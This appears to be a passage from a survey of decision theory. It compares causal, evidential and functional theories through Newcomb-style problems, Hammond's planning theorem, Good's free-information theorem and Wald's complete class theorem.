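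Functional theorists get the million in Newcomb's problem, gain $1,000 on average in Wells's game and average 127 in Weatherson's. The wealth argument therefore supports them against both rivals, as Weatherson allows it might. But it assumes their view that an agent should judge an act by the policy it belongs to, even when she already knows that the policy does badly in her case, as in Bomb. Oesterheld and Conitzer add that no theory can get the best results everywhere, because a problem could always reward people just for using a rival theory.

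### Plans and decision trees

The economist Peter Hammond tried to derive expected utility from conditions on planning, without appealing to traders or losses. His 1988 theorem covers an agent's behavior in every finite decision tree, including trees with chance events. It assumes that at any point she reaches in a tree, she chooses as she would if the rest of the tree were the whole problem. It also assumes that the results she chooses depend only on the results the tree makes available, not on the order of its branches.

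The two assumptions imply independence. Suppose an agent prefers X to Y. In one tree, chance gives her Z with probability 1 − p and otherwise lets her choose between X and Y. By the first assumption, she chooses X. In a second tree, she must choose before the chance event between a mixture of X and Z and a mixture of Y and Z. The available results are the same as in the first tree, so by the second assumption she chooses the mixture with X. A similar argument shows that her preferences are complete and transitive, and adding continuity gives expected utility.

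Hammond's chance events have fixed probabilities, which the agent's later choices don't affect. This leaves open how to draw the tree for Newcomb's problem. A causal theorist puts the forecast first, with the same probabilities whatever the agent chooses. An evidential theorist can put the choice first and then the forecast, which is "one box" with probability 0.9 if the agent takes one box and 0.1 if she takes both. Each theorist can satisfy Hammond's assumptions in her own tree. A functional theorist rejects the first assumption. In counterfactual mugging, for example, she doesn't treat the branch in which the coin lands tails as a separate problem.

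Weatherson has elsewhere proposed a weaker condition, the Single Choice Principle, for problems in which the agent faces only one real choice. If it is rational for her to decide in advance to do X should she get to choose, then X must also be rational when the time comes. Weatherson combines this principle with further assumptions to support a causal theory that permits only ratifiable choices.

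In one version of the transparent Newcomb problem, the game ends at once if the million isn't there. The predictor, who is 90% accurate, has put it there if and only if she foresaw that the agent, on seeing it, would leave the extra $1,000. An evidential theorist values the plan to leave the $1,000 at 0.9 × 1,000,000 = 900,000 and the plan to take it at 0.1 × 1,001,000 = 100,100, so he plans to leave it. But when he sees the million, he takes the $1,000 as well, which violates the principle. A causal theorist who plans after the prediction and a functional theorist both follow their plans, the first by taking the extra $1,000 and the second by leaving it.

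This conflict arises within evidential theory, so an evidential theorist can't dismiss it as a prejudice of causal theorists. But she can explain it, because her plan is evidence about whether she will see a million, and once she has seen it, her act is no longer evidence about that. She can therefore reject the principle without admitting a mistake, and Weatherson grants that violating it needn't lead to a sure loss. A causal theorist has a similar conflict if she makes her plan before the prediction, because her plan can then influence the prediction.

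Schwarz discusses the related principle that, when no relevant information arrives between the choices, any plan that is rational to choose should also be rational to carry out. He finds that some forms of causal theory violate it, as in the Monday offer. If the buyer could choose a whole plan on Monday, she would hold the prediction fixed, and "decline to cancel, then buy a box" would be worth at least 50 cents for one of the boxes. But when she decides only whether to cancel, she expects the same purchase to lose her 25 cents, so she doesn't carry out the plan. An evidential theorist who is sure that she will choose rationally on Tuesday has no such conflict, because she values a first step the same as the best plan that begins with it.

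### Free information

It seems that a rational agent should never refuse free information that she could ignore. I. J. Good published a proof of this in 1967, and Frank Ramsey had sketched a version in the 1920s. In the umbrella example, taking the umbrella is worth 5. If the agent could first learn for certain whether it will rain, she would take it if it will rain and leave it otherwise, which is worth 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 10 = 7.

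The general proof, which Skyrms, in *The Value of Knowledge*, sets out, compares two sums. Let e range over the possible results of looking.

- Choosing now: max over A of Σₑ Σ_S Cr(S and e) × U(A, S).
- Looking first: Σₑ of the max over A of Σ_S Cr(S and e) × U(A, S).

In the first line, the agent picks one act for all the results. In the second, she picks the best act for each result, so she can't do worse.

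Skyrms points out that the proof assumes the agent is certain that she will condition on what she learns and then choose the best act. It also assumes that looking does not alter the states. Costello violates this assumption in an Abbott and Costello film when he lights his only match to make sure that it is dry. Finally, the proof assumes that the credences Cr(S and e) are the same for every act, as they are in Savage's theory.

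Evidential theory violates the last condition. Suppose the agent in Newcomb's problem may look into the closed box before choosing, and the predictor is equally accurate whether or not people look. An evidential theorist knows that if she looks, she will take both boxes whatever she sees. The news value of looking is therefore $101,000, compared with $900,000 for choosing without looking. Wells calculates that she would pay up to $799,000 not to look. A functional theorist can look and still take one box, though Wells thinks it would be insane to take only a box that one can see is empty.

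Causal theory seems to do better. Skyrms points out that Gibbard and Harper's version is in effect a reformulation of Savage's, and argues that the proof also works for other versions if the states are dependency hypotheses. Schwarz calls that argument "hand-wavy" and suspects it is fallacious. One problem is that the decision to look can itself be evidence. Suppose a predictor has put $100 in box A if she foresaw that the agent would ignore a note, and in box B if she foresaw that the agent would read it. The predictor is 90% accurate, and the note names the right box 60% of the time. The agent may open only one box, and is now 90% sure she will ignore the note. Her credence that the money is in A is then 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82. If she reads the note, she will conclude from having read it that the money is probably in B, whatever the note says, and she will open B. By her present credences,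 opening B is worth $18, while opening A without reading the note is worth $82. So a causal theorist can also refuse free information.

Nielsen (2024) studies which ways of supposing and learning avoid this kind of harm when the decision to look isn't itself evidence. He considers theories that weight utilities by credences under a supposition, and varies both the supposition and the learning rule. Under his assumptions, free information never has negative value if and only if the agent supposes by imaging, with a single nearest world for each possibility, and learns by conditioning.

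Nielsen takes this to favour causal theory, but an agent can suppose by imaging and still take one box, if her nearest worlds keep the predictor's accuracy fixed instead of the forecast. She also takes one box after looking, because she supposes that if she took both, the box would have been empty. Like a causal theorist, she is no worse off for looking. The result does count against ordinary evidential theory for anyone who believes that free information can't hurt. An evidential theorist has an independent reason to doubt that, since she thinks that looking brings bad news about what the box contains.

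### Domination across worlds

The statistician Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, gives another argument for maximising expected utility. It starts from a fixed list of possible worlds and the utility each policy would have in each of them. If the list is finite and the agent can randomise between policies, then a policy maximises a weighted sum of utilities across the worlds whenever no other available policy does better in all of them. The weights aren't negative and add up to 1, so they can serve as probabilities.

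Suppose there are two worlds. Policy X has utilities of 3 and 0 in them, policy Y has 0 and 3, and policy Z has 1 and 1. No weighting of the worlds makes Z the best, because X or Y always scores at least 1.5. But tossing a coin between X and Y also gives an expected utility of 1.5 in each world, so Z is worse than an available policy in both.

A predictor can undermine this argument by responding to the policy. If she makes sure that people who toss coins get nothing, there is no longer an available policy that does better than Z in both worlds, but Z still doesn't maximise any weighted sum. The theorem doesn't apply here because it requires a randomised policy's utility in each world to be the average of the utilities of the policies it mixes.

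Even without coins, the best policy in Newcomb's problem depends on which worlds are listed, just as the result of Savage's formula depended on the choice of states. If the worlds are the two possible forecasts, one-boxing is not the best policy under any weights. It is the best policy if the worlds are instead "predictor right" and "predictor wrong", and "predictor right" has enough weight. A functional theorist rejects the list of forecasts because worlds are supposed to stay fixed while the policy varies, and the forecast varies with the policy. The theorem takes a list of worlds as given, so it can't settle which list to use.

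In counterfactual mugging, everyone can accept the same list of worlds, because the coin lands heads or tails whatever the agent's policy is. Neither paying nor refusing is worse in both worlds. Paying is best if the weight on heads is above 1/101, and refusing is best if it is below. The theorem therefore allows both the payer's weight of 1/2 and the refuser's weight of 0.
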